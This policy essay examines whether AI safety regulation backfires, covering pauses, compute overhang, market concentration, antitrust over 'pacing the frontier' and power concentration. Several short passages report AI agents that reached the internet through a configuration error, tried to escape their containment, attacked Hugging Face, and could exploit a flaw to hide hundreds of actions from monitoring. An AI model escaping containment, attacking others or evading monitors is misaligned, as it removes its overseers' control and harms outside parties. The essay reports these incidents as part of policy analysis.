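Delaying releases reduces the American lead less than limiting development does. If American companies keep building but hold each new model back for six months, Chinese companies also wait six months to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore argues that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. So the premise that followers keep their speed is weakest for rules that require testing before release, which many proposals for regulating frontier AI include.

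Governments can also slow the developers who are behind. American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting computers abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. New American controls target these sources, and the president of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, has said it will train its models more slowly as a result. Chinese companies may find ways around the controls or make better chips of their own, so the lead could shrink again.

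The premise about care is harder to test. If developers who publish their models took the lead, mistakes would be harder to undo. But the companies in front aren't reliably careful either. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

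Falling behind in a race to develop AI may make developers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. A game played by volunteers is only weak evidence about companies. But if companies behave similarly, a rule that puts one of them behind might tempt it to cut corners on safety, while a rival that catches up would feel less pressure to do so.

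AI development can also escape a rule without moving abroad. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They want laws to apply to companies that spend a great deal on AI, whatever the size of each model, which would prevent a company from escaping the law by building a smaller one.

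The argument that a safety rule can raise the risk it targets is strong against a long halt in one country but weak against a few weeks of testing before each release. If a developer keeps working during the tests, each release is delayed by those few weeks, but the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next.

### Whether a pause would store up danger

A pause could backfire even if every developer obeyed it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, after an open letter had called for a halt to the training of more powerful models. Her argument runs as follows:

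1. A pause stops companies from training better models but does not stop chips from improving.
2. When the pause ends, companies use the better chips all at once, and AI improves suddenly.
3. A sudden improvement is more dangerous than a gradual one, because researchers have less time to find and correct faults.
4. Safety research goes slowly during the pause, because researchers can study only the old models.
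5. The extra danger therefore exceeds whatever safety the pause provides.

Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. AI systems would then run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Governments could lift the pause gradually, but she expects politics to make this hasty or haphazard. She also expects a realistic pause to leave out some countries, which would attract the least cautious researchers.

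The stockpile of computing power is real, but its size depends on how long the pause lasts and what investors do. Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst who also opposes a pause, expects one to frighten investors and lead companies to use some of their computing power for other things, leaving less for the sudden leap. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which argues against him and includes his reply, discounts the stockpile for a different reason, arguing that extra chips would speed up AI progress far less than AI systems taking over AI research.

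In the main version of Gan's model, slower development lowers the risk even though computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. A company that halves its research effort finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because the growth in computing power makes up for much of the lost effort. The extra four months or so reduce the risk by giving safety researchers more time to work. This assumes that the researchers make steady progress, which Belrose doubts.

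She bases her doubt on the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory, with little success. But during a pause, researchers could still study existing models. When she wrote, GPT-4 was among the most capable models, and she thought researchers had little left to learn from it because developers could already make it behave quite well. If a pause began in late 2026, researchers would have much more to investigate, because they could study AI agents that have tried to escape their developer's controls.

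A pause doesn't necessarily backfire even if it produces a sudden leap. The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often don't say whether they think a leap makes a pause harmful or only less useful than it seems. Suppose research during a pause would lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, and the leap afterwards would add one percentage point. The pause would still reduce the risk to 9%. It would backfire only if the leap added more than two points.

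Belrose and Leicht give more weight to the kind of pause that governments would adopt in practice. Leicht fears that public anger at AI would lead to a halt in the United States alone, with no controls on chip exports and no limits on how companies use their models internally. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the data centre moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI laws. Other supporters describe a pause as a stopgap until there is international regulation. In the discussion of her essay, Belrose answers that calling a pause a stopgap does not bring about a global agreement. This is fair, so supporters have to defend the national pause on its own merits in case no agreement comes.

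### OpenAI's pause in 2026

AI companies have since stopped work without a law requiring them to. By August 2026, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

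In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws the company hadn't known about, and OpenAI says it fixed them before training restarted.

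This is evidence against the claim that safety work stalls during a pause, at least for work on keeping AI systems contained, where researchers still had plenty to find. In an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but the two groups have not verified the fixes. This does not show that researchers also got better at giving AI systems safe aims, the research Belrose had in mind.

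The pause lasted a month at most, so it is a poor test of whether a sudden leap follows a pause. At Belrose's rate of improvement, the computing power a dollar buys rises by only about 2% in a month. Total computing power grows faster, by about 12% a month at Gan's rate, and would quadruple during a year-long pause.

OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, so it had little reason to hide its work or move it abroad. A company under a legal pause might do both. OpenAI stopped after a security failure that frightened it. Its example shows that a leading developer can stop briefly and start again, but not that it would do so if it thought its models were safe and a rival was about to overtake it.

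### Paperwork in place of safety work

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation might burden research on AI safety. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical case. Alice works on a company's safety team and worries that a new model has dangerous capabilities nobody has explored. But under rules Congress wrote before the latest methods existed, the regulator will not approve the model until it gets better at recognising people with facial tattoos and heavy piercings. Alice's manager orders her to work only on that problem.

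The essay compares this with the ethics boards that must approve research on human subjects, but it gives no figures on how much useful work the boards prevent or how many people they protect. It gives a more specific example from the energy industry, where American environmental law requires the government to study the effects of many projects before approving them. According to the essay, oil and gas projects enjoy exemptions that speed them up, while many similar renewable energy projects do not. The law's procedures can therefore work against its purpose by delaying cleaner energy more than dirtier energy, but this doesn't show that the law as a whole has harmed the environment.

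Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how the same thing could happen with limits based on computing power. Officials would have to decide whether to count the calculations used to create artificial training data, or those in a training run that failed and had to start again. Companies could arrange their work to stay just below the limit, and regulators might respond by auditing how they train their models. Both sides would then spend time and money measuring computing power without making any model safer.

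When a rule takes researchers away from safety work at one company, its effect on overall risk depends on what it makes other companies do. Suppose one company has 100 safety researchers and a rule diverts 20 of them to writing useless reports. A second company has five, and the rule makes it hire 25 more for real safety work. The first company becomes less safe, but the two together now have 110 people working on safety instead of 105. If the second company would have hired those people anyway, the rule's only effect is to take 20 researchers off safety work at the first.

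The first company could also hire 20 lawyers to write the reports. The rule would then add an ordinary compliance cost and leave the company's safety research unchanged. The rule backfires only if it diverts researchers, computing power or attention from the company's safety work, and if the work lost is worth more than the safety work the rule adds elsewhere.

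## How regulation concentrates markets

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it burdens small companies more than large ones. If a rule makes every AI developer hire twenty lawyers, a small company pays about as much for them as a large one does, but this takes a larger share of its income and may drive it out of business. Some critics add that large companies ask for rules for this reason. The result would be greater *market concentration*, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Concentration is a countervailing risk because firms with few rivals can charge more and have less reason to improve what they sell.

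### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and reports. Before the law, two developers of very different sizes each keep 15% of their revenue as profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
| Profit margin after the law | −5% | 14.8% |

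The small firm now loses $5 million a year. It could raise its prices, but the large firm hardly needs to raise its own, so customers would leave. A start-up is in an even worse position, because it needs the $20 million before it has sold anything.

The cost favours the large firm because it is fixed, not because it is high. A fee of 1% of revenue would take $1 million from the small firm and $100 million from the large one, and neither would gain an advantage. Many real rules impose costs that are partly fixed and partly rise with a firm's size. A developer with more models has more to test, but it can reuse the same staff and software. Lawmakers can also exempt firms below a certain size.

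Some firms should leave the market. If a company cannot afford to find out whether its product is dangerous, driving it out may be part of the rule's purpose. Regulation does the clearest harm when paperwork forces a firm to close even though its product was already safe.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. It ranges from nearly zero for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

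Take a market in which three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20%:

50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800

Now the smallest firm closes, and its customers divide between the other two in proportion to their size. The survivors hold 62.5% and 37.5%:

62.5² + 37.5² ≈ 5,300

The increase depends on where the customers go. The index would reach 5,800 if they all moved to the largest firm, or 5,000 if they all moved to the second-largest.

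A higher index is a warning of harm but doesn't measure it, because two firms may compete more fiercely than five that quietly agree on prices. The baseline matters here too, because the smallest firm might have closed without the rule.

### Websites and the GDPR

Some of the best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that authorities began enforcing in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue. Most large websites share such data with outside vendors that sell the sites' advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos.

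Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

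Legal risk to websites, as well as fixed costs, could have caused the concentration. A website risks a fine for sharing data with a vendor, so each vendor has to be useful enough to justify that risk. Websites may also trust large vendors more to comply with the law. A small vendor can therefore lose customers even if its own compliance costs are low. Concentration did not depend on whether a website asked users for consent, so Johnson and colleagues found no sign that users drove the change.

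Vendor use returned to its old level by the end of 2018. In the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the overall increase in concentration had also disappeared by then. The effects persisted only among advertising vendors, the type that regulators examined most closely.

The recovery may have happened because websites needed a few months to learn how to use small vendors lawfully, or because they stopped expecting fines. European authorities fined no website vendors in 2018, and 21 of 30 national authorities later reported that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Where people rated the local regulator as strict, websites' cuts were more likely to last. That pattern and the advertising exception both suggest that the effect faded partly because enforcement was weak. The 17% was therefore not a permanent result of the GDPR, but a strictly enforced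 privacy law could still reduce competition.

Johnson and colleagues observed which vendors the websites chose but not what the websites paid, so their data can't show whether Google and Facebook used their larger shares to raise prices.

### Apps that nobody launched

Regulation can also reduce competition by discouraging new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

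Losing new apps matters more than losing existing ones. A developer knows what an existing app earns and will abandon it only if complying would cost more. In theory, then, most of the apps that left should have had few users. But developers cannot know in advance what a new app will earn.

Suppose ten developers each plan to spend $80,000 on an app. Nine of the apps would earn $20,000 each and one would earn $820,000, but nobody knows which. The average app would earn $100,000, so all ten go ahead. If a privacy law raises the cost to $110,000, none of them do, and the public loses the one success along with the nine failures. This account fits the data, in which the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number.

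In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was ready. These answers support the claim that the GDPR caused at least some of the losses. How many is harder to say, because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison.

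Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps by 32%. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. They derived this figure from a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, rather than measuring it directly.

Neither GDPR study puts a value on the privacy people gained, so neither shows that the law did more harm than good. Apps did become less intrusive, though that trend began before the law. If the model's estimate is right and app users lost 32% of their surplus, the extra privacy would have to be worth at least that much to them for the law to have left them no worse off. The GDPR also covers banks, hospitals, shops and employers, so a judgment of the whole law would have to include its effects there.

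### Toys, banks and generic drugs

In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. The next year Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. A $1,000 test would add $5 to the price of each toy for a workshop that makes 200, but a tenth of a cent for a factory that makes a million. The law also let large manufacturers apply to use their own laboratories, and Mattel got permission. Small toymakers protested, and in 2011 Congress eased some of the testing requirements for firms with sales of up to about $1 million a year.

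The toy law is a good example of how a fixed cost falls on small firms, including firms that had nothing to do with the recalls. It is weaker evidence that regulation concentrates markets. To show that, a critic would need to know how many toymakers closed because of the law and what share of the market they had held.

The number of American banks was falling long before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and people can easily mistake that old trend for an effect of the law. Klement on Investing's *Companies don't always oppose regulation* makes the common claim that financial regulation after the 2008 crisis greatly accelerated bank consolidation. Dodd-Frank did burden small banks, which had fewer lawyers and compliance staff. But the number of insured banks and savings institutions had already fallen from about 17,900 in 1984 to about 7,700 in 2010, or roughly 3.2% a year. It then fell somewhat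 faster, by roughly 3.8% a year, to about 4,500 in 2024.

The clearer change was that almost nobody opened a new bank after the crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made banking less profitable. The new rules therefore explain at most a quarter of it. Dodd-Frank may have contributed to concentration, but much less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

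Other regulated markets have plenty of competitors. Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules. He concedes that there might be more without the rules and that chains probably find them easier to follow. But restaurants are a poor comparison for frontier AI because they are cheap to open and each serves only a small area.

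Generic drugs are a better comparison, because medicines are expensive to develop. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an existing American drug often had to repeat costly trials of its safety and effectiveness. Congress then let these companies rely on the original trials if they proved that their version was equivalent, though they still needed the government's approval. Generics rose from about 19% of prescriptions in 1984 to about 90% today, helped also by state laws that let pharmacists substitute a generic for a brand. A regulator could similarly reduce small AI developers' costs by letting them reuse safety tests that others had paid for.

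### Why companies ask for regulation

Regulation can concentrate a market by accident, but some critics think companies plan it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that keeps competitors out may be worth millions to each of a few firms but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms have a strong reason to lobby, while most customers never notice the rule.

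The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide who could fly which routes in the United States, is a standard example. According to a column in Townhall, it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. Exempting small firms from paperwork would not have helped, because the board could refuse to let them in. A licensing system for AI would give officials a similar power, while a disclosure rule would not.

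Regulation that benefits an industry can also have sincere supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Businesses in the bootleggers' position need not deceive anyone, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol.

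Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger studied which American businesses lobbied for new rules between 1999 and 2020. According to Klement on Investing's summary, about two-thirds of the lobbying reports that took a clear position supported regulation. Larger companies and those with larger market shares were more likely to support it. This fits the idea that leading firms gain when regulation raises their rivals' costs.

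Klement on Investing goes further and concludes that regulation and concentration go together in every industry, but lobbying reports cannot establish that because they show which companies supported a rule, not what happened to the market afterwards. Large firms may also support a rule for reasons that don't harm anyone else. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, for instance, two companies want a minimum safety standard because it holds them to promises they would otherwise break.

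Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* describes another reason. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it helped them regain customers in European countries that had restricted American meat. When Congress strengthened the system in 1906, the packers persuaded it to keep taxpayers paying for the inspectors. The economist Patrick Newman says the law extended compliance requirements to the packers' smaller competitors. Malone News presents this as capture, and it may well have been. But we can't infer from the packers' motives how many people the inspections saved from bad meat, and we would need to know that to judge whether the law did more harm than good.

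### The dispute over "pacing the frontier"

Anthropic has faced the same suspicion for some time. In October 2025 David Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to disclose safety information. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere about the dangers.

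In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. He wanted time to make AI safer after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and AI began to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
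2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The second step caused the most trouble, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety.

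Sacks answered the next day in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had a "duopoly" and could slow down whenever they liked, and that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also argued that they already had good commercial reasons for caution, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

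### How a slowdown could work as a cartel

A cartel normally restricts output to raise prices, but AI companies could gain from agreeing to spend less even if prices stayed the same. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year to keep up with the other. If both cut their spending to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion and neither falls behind, but their customers wait longer for better models.

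The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a joint slowdown appeals to the leading AI companies because they could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but its losses also grew because its costs rose faster than its revenue.

The article also gives a historical reason to worry about outside evaluators. American railway companies once lobbied for a requirement to publish their rates. Published rates let every member of the cartel see who was undercutting the others, so customers lost the secret discounts that had kept prices down. Evaluators inside AI companies could similarly make sure that no company quietly speeds up.

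This is a good argument, but it applies equally to an agreement with no commercial motive. Companies that slow down for safety also need to know that their rivals are slowing down. In Gan's model of an AI race, the same shared limit on research would protect the public and save the companies money. Calling the agreement a cartel therefore explains how the companies might profit from it, but not whether the extra safety is worth the delay.

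Some of the danger depends on what information the evaluators pass on. Rivals learn little about a company's business from a report that it skipped a safety test, but a report on its prices, costs or release dates could help them coordinate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to restrict such information and keep making their own decisions.

### Replies from both sides

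Amodei's main reply, made in an August exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, is that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He preferred stricter tests for the best models than for others, and limits on pace that would not apply to companies still catching up. Such a limit would reduce the leaders' advantage, and could backfire by letting less careful developers take the lead. Opponents cannot consistently say that the same rule would both let followers take the lead and keep them out of the market.

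Critics can say that the final law might look quite different. The American Conservative warns that regulation will impose costs only established companies can afford, and that open models may be the real target. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open models, but Anthropic's preferences do not bind Congress. A requirement that starts with the most capable models could later spread to cheaper ones. The argument about small developers therefore depends on the text of a bill and on how easily officials could extend its requirements.

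In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation should require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators, and limit both AI's improvement of itself and the overall pace of development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) replied that the people evaluating Anthropic's competitors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

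Those ties are a separate problem from market concentration. According to The American Conservative, the evaluator METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article also includes METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. Even an honest evaluator might struggle to appear impartial with such ties. This is a reason for the government to choose evaluators without them, but not much of a reason to leave the companies unexamined.

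Karpf (2026) shares the critics' distrust of Amodei but draws a different conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. For someone with that worry, rules that the companies do not write are part of the remedy.

### Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that the regulation would create barriers to entry and the exemption would let the companies protected by those barriers cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

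Former officials with different politics also doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption.

These statements are more convincing about sharing safety information than about slowing down. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this guidance may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal exemptions give only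 partial protection. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic discussed a coordinated pause.

Sacks's advice runs into this difficulty. He told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Five days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) says the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and does not claim that their safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

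In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The lawsuit shows that the legal risk Amodei described was real enough for someone to sue, though the judge's decision does not establish that the companies made an unlawful agreement. A company can avoid the risk by slowing down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its rivals may keep going.

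### From a company's motives to a rule's effects

Support from established companies is a reason to examine a proposed rule closely, but it does not show that the rule is harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of proposed rules would entrench the leading companies, and that those companies support 80% of these rules and 40% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, they would support 24 that would entrench them and 28 that would not. Knowing that they support a rule would therefore raise the chance that it would entrench them from 30% to about 46%, which is not enough to settle the question.

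The example also covers only entrenchment. A rule that helps the leading companies can still do more good than harm if the danger it removes is large enough, and a rule they oppose can be useless.

Motives are also a poor guide because nearly everyone in the dispute has some interest in the outcome. Anthropic could gain from rules that burden its rivals, but Gomez runs a competing business, and Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in young companies. Discounting only one side's arguments for self-interest would bias the result.

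It is more useful to ask which companies a rule burdens most. If a rule costs every developer $20 million, the leaders may gain from it even though they pay too. If it requires only the leaders to delay their models, they lose at least some of their advantage. The Townhall column about airlines suggests relying on product liability instead of audits, because a company's liability grows with the harm its product causes, while an audit costs much the same for everyone. That is a fair point about competition, but courts award damages only after someone has suffered harm, and a small company may be unable to pay them. The columnist says he asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to assemble the case and that it wrote nearly all of the column, but this does not strengthen the argument.

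### How concentrated frontier AI already is

A rule deserves blame only for the concentration it adds, and frontier AI is already concentrated. How concentrated it is depends on which companies belong in the market, which is hard to decide. If Sacks is right about a duopoly and the two companies are equal in size, the Herfindahl index is 5,000. If the market consists of the four companies in the antitrust lawsuit, with equal shares, the index is 2,500. Both figures are well above the American threshold of 1,800. With ten equal competitors, including Chinese companies and developers of open models, the index would be 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and each would be higher if the shares were unequal.

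Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation. Models improve as developers use more computing power, so the companies with the most chips have an advantage that is hard to match. He says open models help only partly, because people still need chips to run them.

The cost of computing works like a fixed compliance cost, but is much larger. If a frontier model costs $500 million to develop, in line with the estimate by Anderljung and colleagues, a yearly compliance bill of $20 million adds 4%. The $100 million firm in the earlier example could not have built the model even without regulation. Regulation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few companies work at the frontier.

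Regulation could matter more for companies just behind the frontier and for those that adapt existing models. Open models put pressure on the leaders because customers can switch to them, and according to the Townhall column, Meta's best open model is only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competition also gives people a choice of safeguards. The American Conservative reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company could not use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. A rule that removed such alternatives would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

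The Herfindahl index is a poor guide to that loss. Suppose two companies each hold 45% of a market and ten small ones hold 1% each. The index is 4,060, and the ten small companies contribute only 10 points. If a rule closes all ten and the leaders divide their customers equally, the index rises to 5,000. But the larger loss may come later. As with the apps that nobody launched, one of the ten might have grown into a serious competitor, and nobody could have known in advance which one.

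## How safety rules can concentrate political power and control of AI

Control of AI depends on who may use the strongest systems, who makes that decision, and whether courts, legislators or outside researchers can check it. Market share is a poor guide to this. Ten developers could compete fiercely while one official decided who may use their best models, and a market with only two developers could still be open to every customer. Safety rules can concentrate control, as when licensing gives officials a decision they did not have before, or spread it, as when disclosure gives outsiders information that companies would have kept to themselves.

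### Howard's argument

Howard reasons from two possible futures. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, licensing its development would be unnecessary and a few companies would profit, which he thinks people could live with. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, he fears that licensing could destroy society:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
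2. Regulators who want that guarantee must keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build better models.
4. The full model stays with a few large companies and governments, and with anyone who steals it.
5. People who want power take over those organisations, or the board that grants the licences.
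6. The gap keeps growing until only violence can close it.

Nobody can make a general-purpose model perfectly safe, but regulators can require less than that. A law can require tests and reports without forcing anyone to restrict access to the model. Howard's argument applies to licensing and limits on release, but much less to disclosure, which he favours.

Companies have also restricted access without a law requiring it. In June 2026 Anthropic sold the public a version of its newest model with safeguards and gave selected partners a version with fewer. This is the divide Howard predicted, but a safety rule is responsible only for how much it widens that divide.

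A licensing board's power depends on its legal limits. Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world. That fear is reasonable if the board can refuse applicants at will, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with new airlines. A board has much less power if it must license every developer who meets a published standard and a court can overturn its refusals.

Howard's own account of how AI develops weakens the claim that licensing would make the gap permanent. He says that better AI helps its owners build still better AI, and that Google's data, chips and data centres reinforce one another. Both effects would occur without a licensing law. Suppose AI lets the leading company do 1.5 months of research each month and its rival 1.2. A six-month lead would grow to more than 13 months in two years. An unregulated race could therefore concentrate power faster than a rule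 that slowed the leader.

Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law covering only finished products would have missed the attack. Howard could count testing as a use, but regulators would then need to know what happens inside the lab, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

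### What governments want from AI

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, worries more about governments than about companies, which are Howard's main concern. Most of the damage from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so he expects officials to neglect the risk, as he thinks they neglect public debt and climate change. Officials have much stronger reasons to compete with rival armies and to please organised groups at home.

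Tabarrok's main example is nuclear technology. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power so heavily that the industry stagnated, yet they raced to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to do the same with AI, with regulation slowing its development overall but favouring the worst uses, such as autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing.

The nuclear example shows that rules for civilians do not restrain armies, but not that the rules made armies more dangerous, since the United States built the bomb before it had a civilian nuclear industry to regulate. Armies buy much of their AI technology from private companies, so a rule that slows those companies also slows armies, unless the law exempts military work. Tabarrok's argument is therefore a good reason to check whether a bill contains that exemption.

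The commenter cousin_it asked why anyone should trust companies with humanity's survival if governments are too short-sighted. Tabarrok replied that markets reward owners for looking ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the price of a farm doesn't reflect damage to the neighbours, and an AI company's share price likewise leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

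Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted in the same discussion that regulation often goes wrong, but compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without the operation. Richard Ngo replied that strong regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or by putting governments in charge of making AI safe when they are worse at it than companies.

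Much of this disagreement is about how likely extinction is without regulation. Suppose a rule adds five percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The rule is then worth accepting only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least five points. That is a sixteenth of the risk for someone who puts it at 80%, but half of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%.

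Kokotajlo's minimum proposal would have companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build a very powerful AI in secret. His most ambitious proposal would move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, where member countries would vote on each major training run. Many governments would watch the project, but anyone who took control of it would have no rival.

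### If one person could destroy civilisation

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the hardest argument to answer for people who fear surveillance more than technology. Bostrom imagines physicists discovering how to make a nuclear explosion by running a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. No government could have kept those materials from everyone.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments get much better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade.

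Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in 100 million would use a weapon that could devastate civilisation, a world of eight billion people would have 80 attackers. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 8%.

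Bostrom describes a possible system of near-perfect policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he warns that it would make totalitarian rule much easier.

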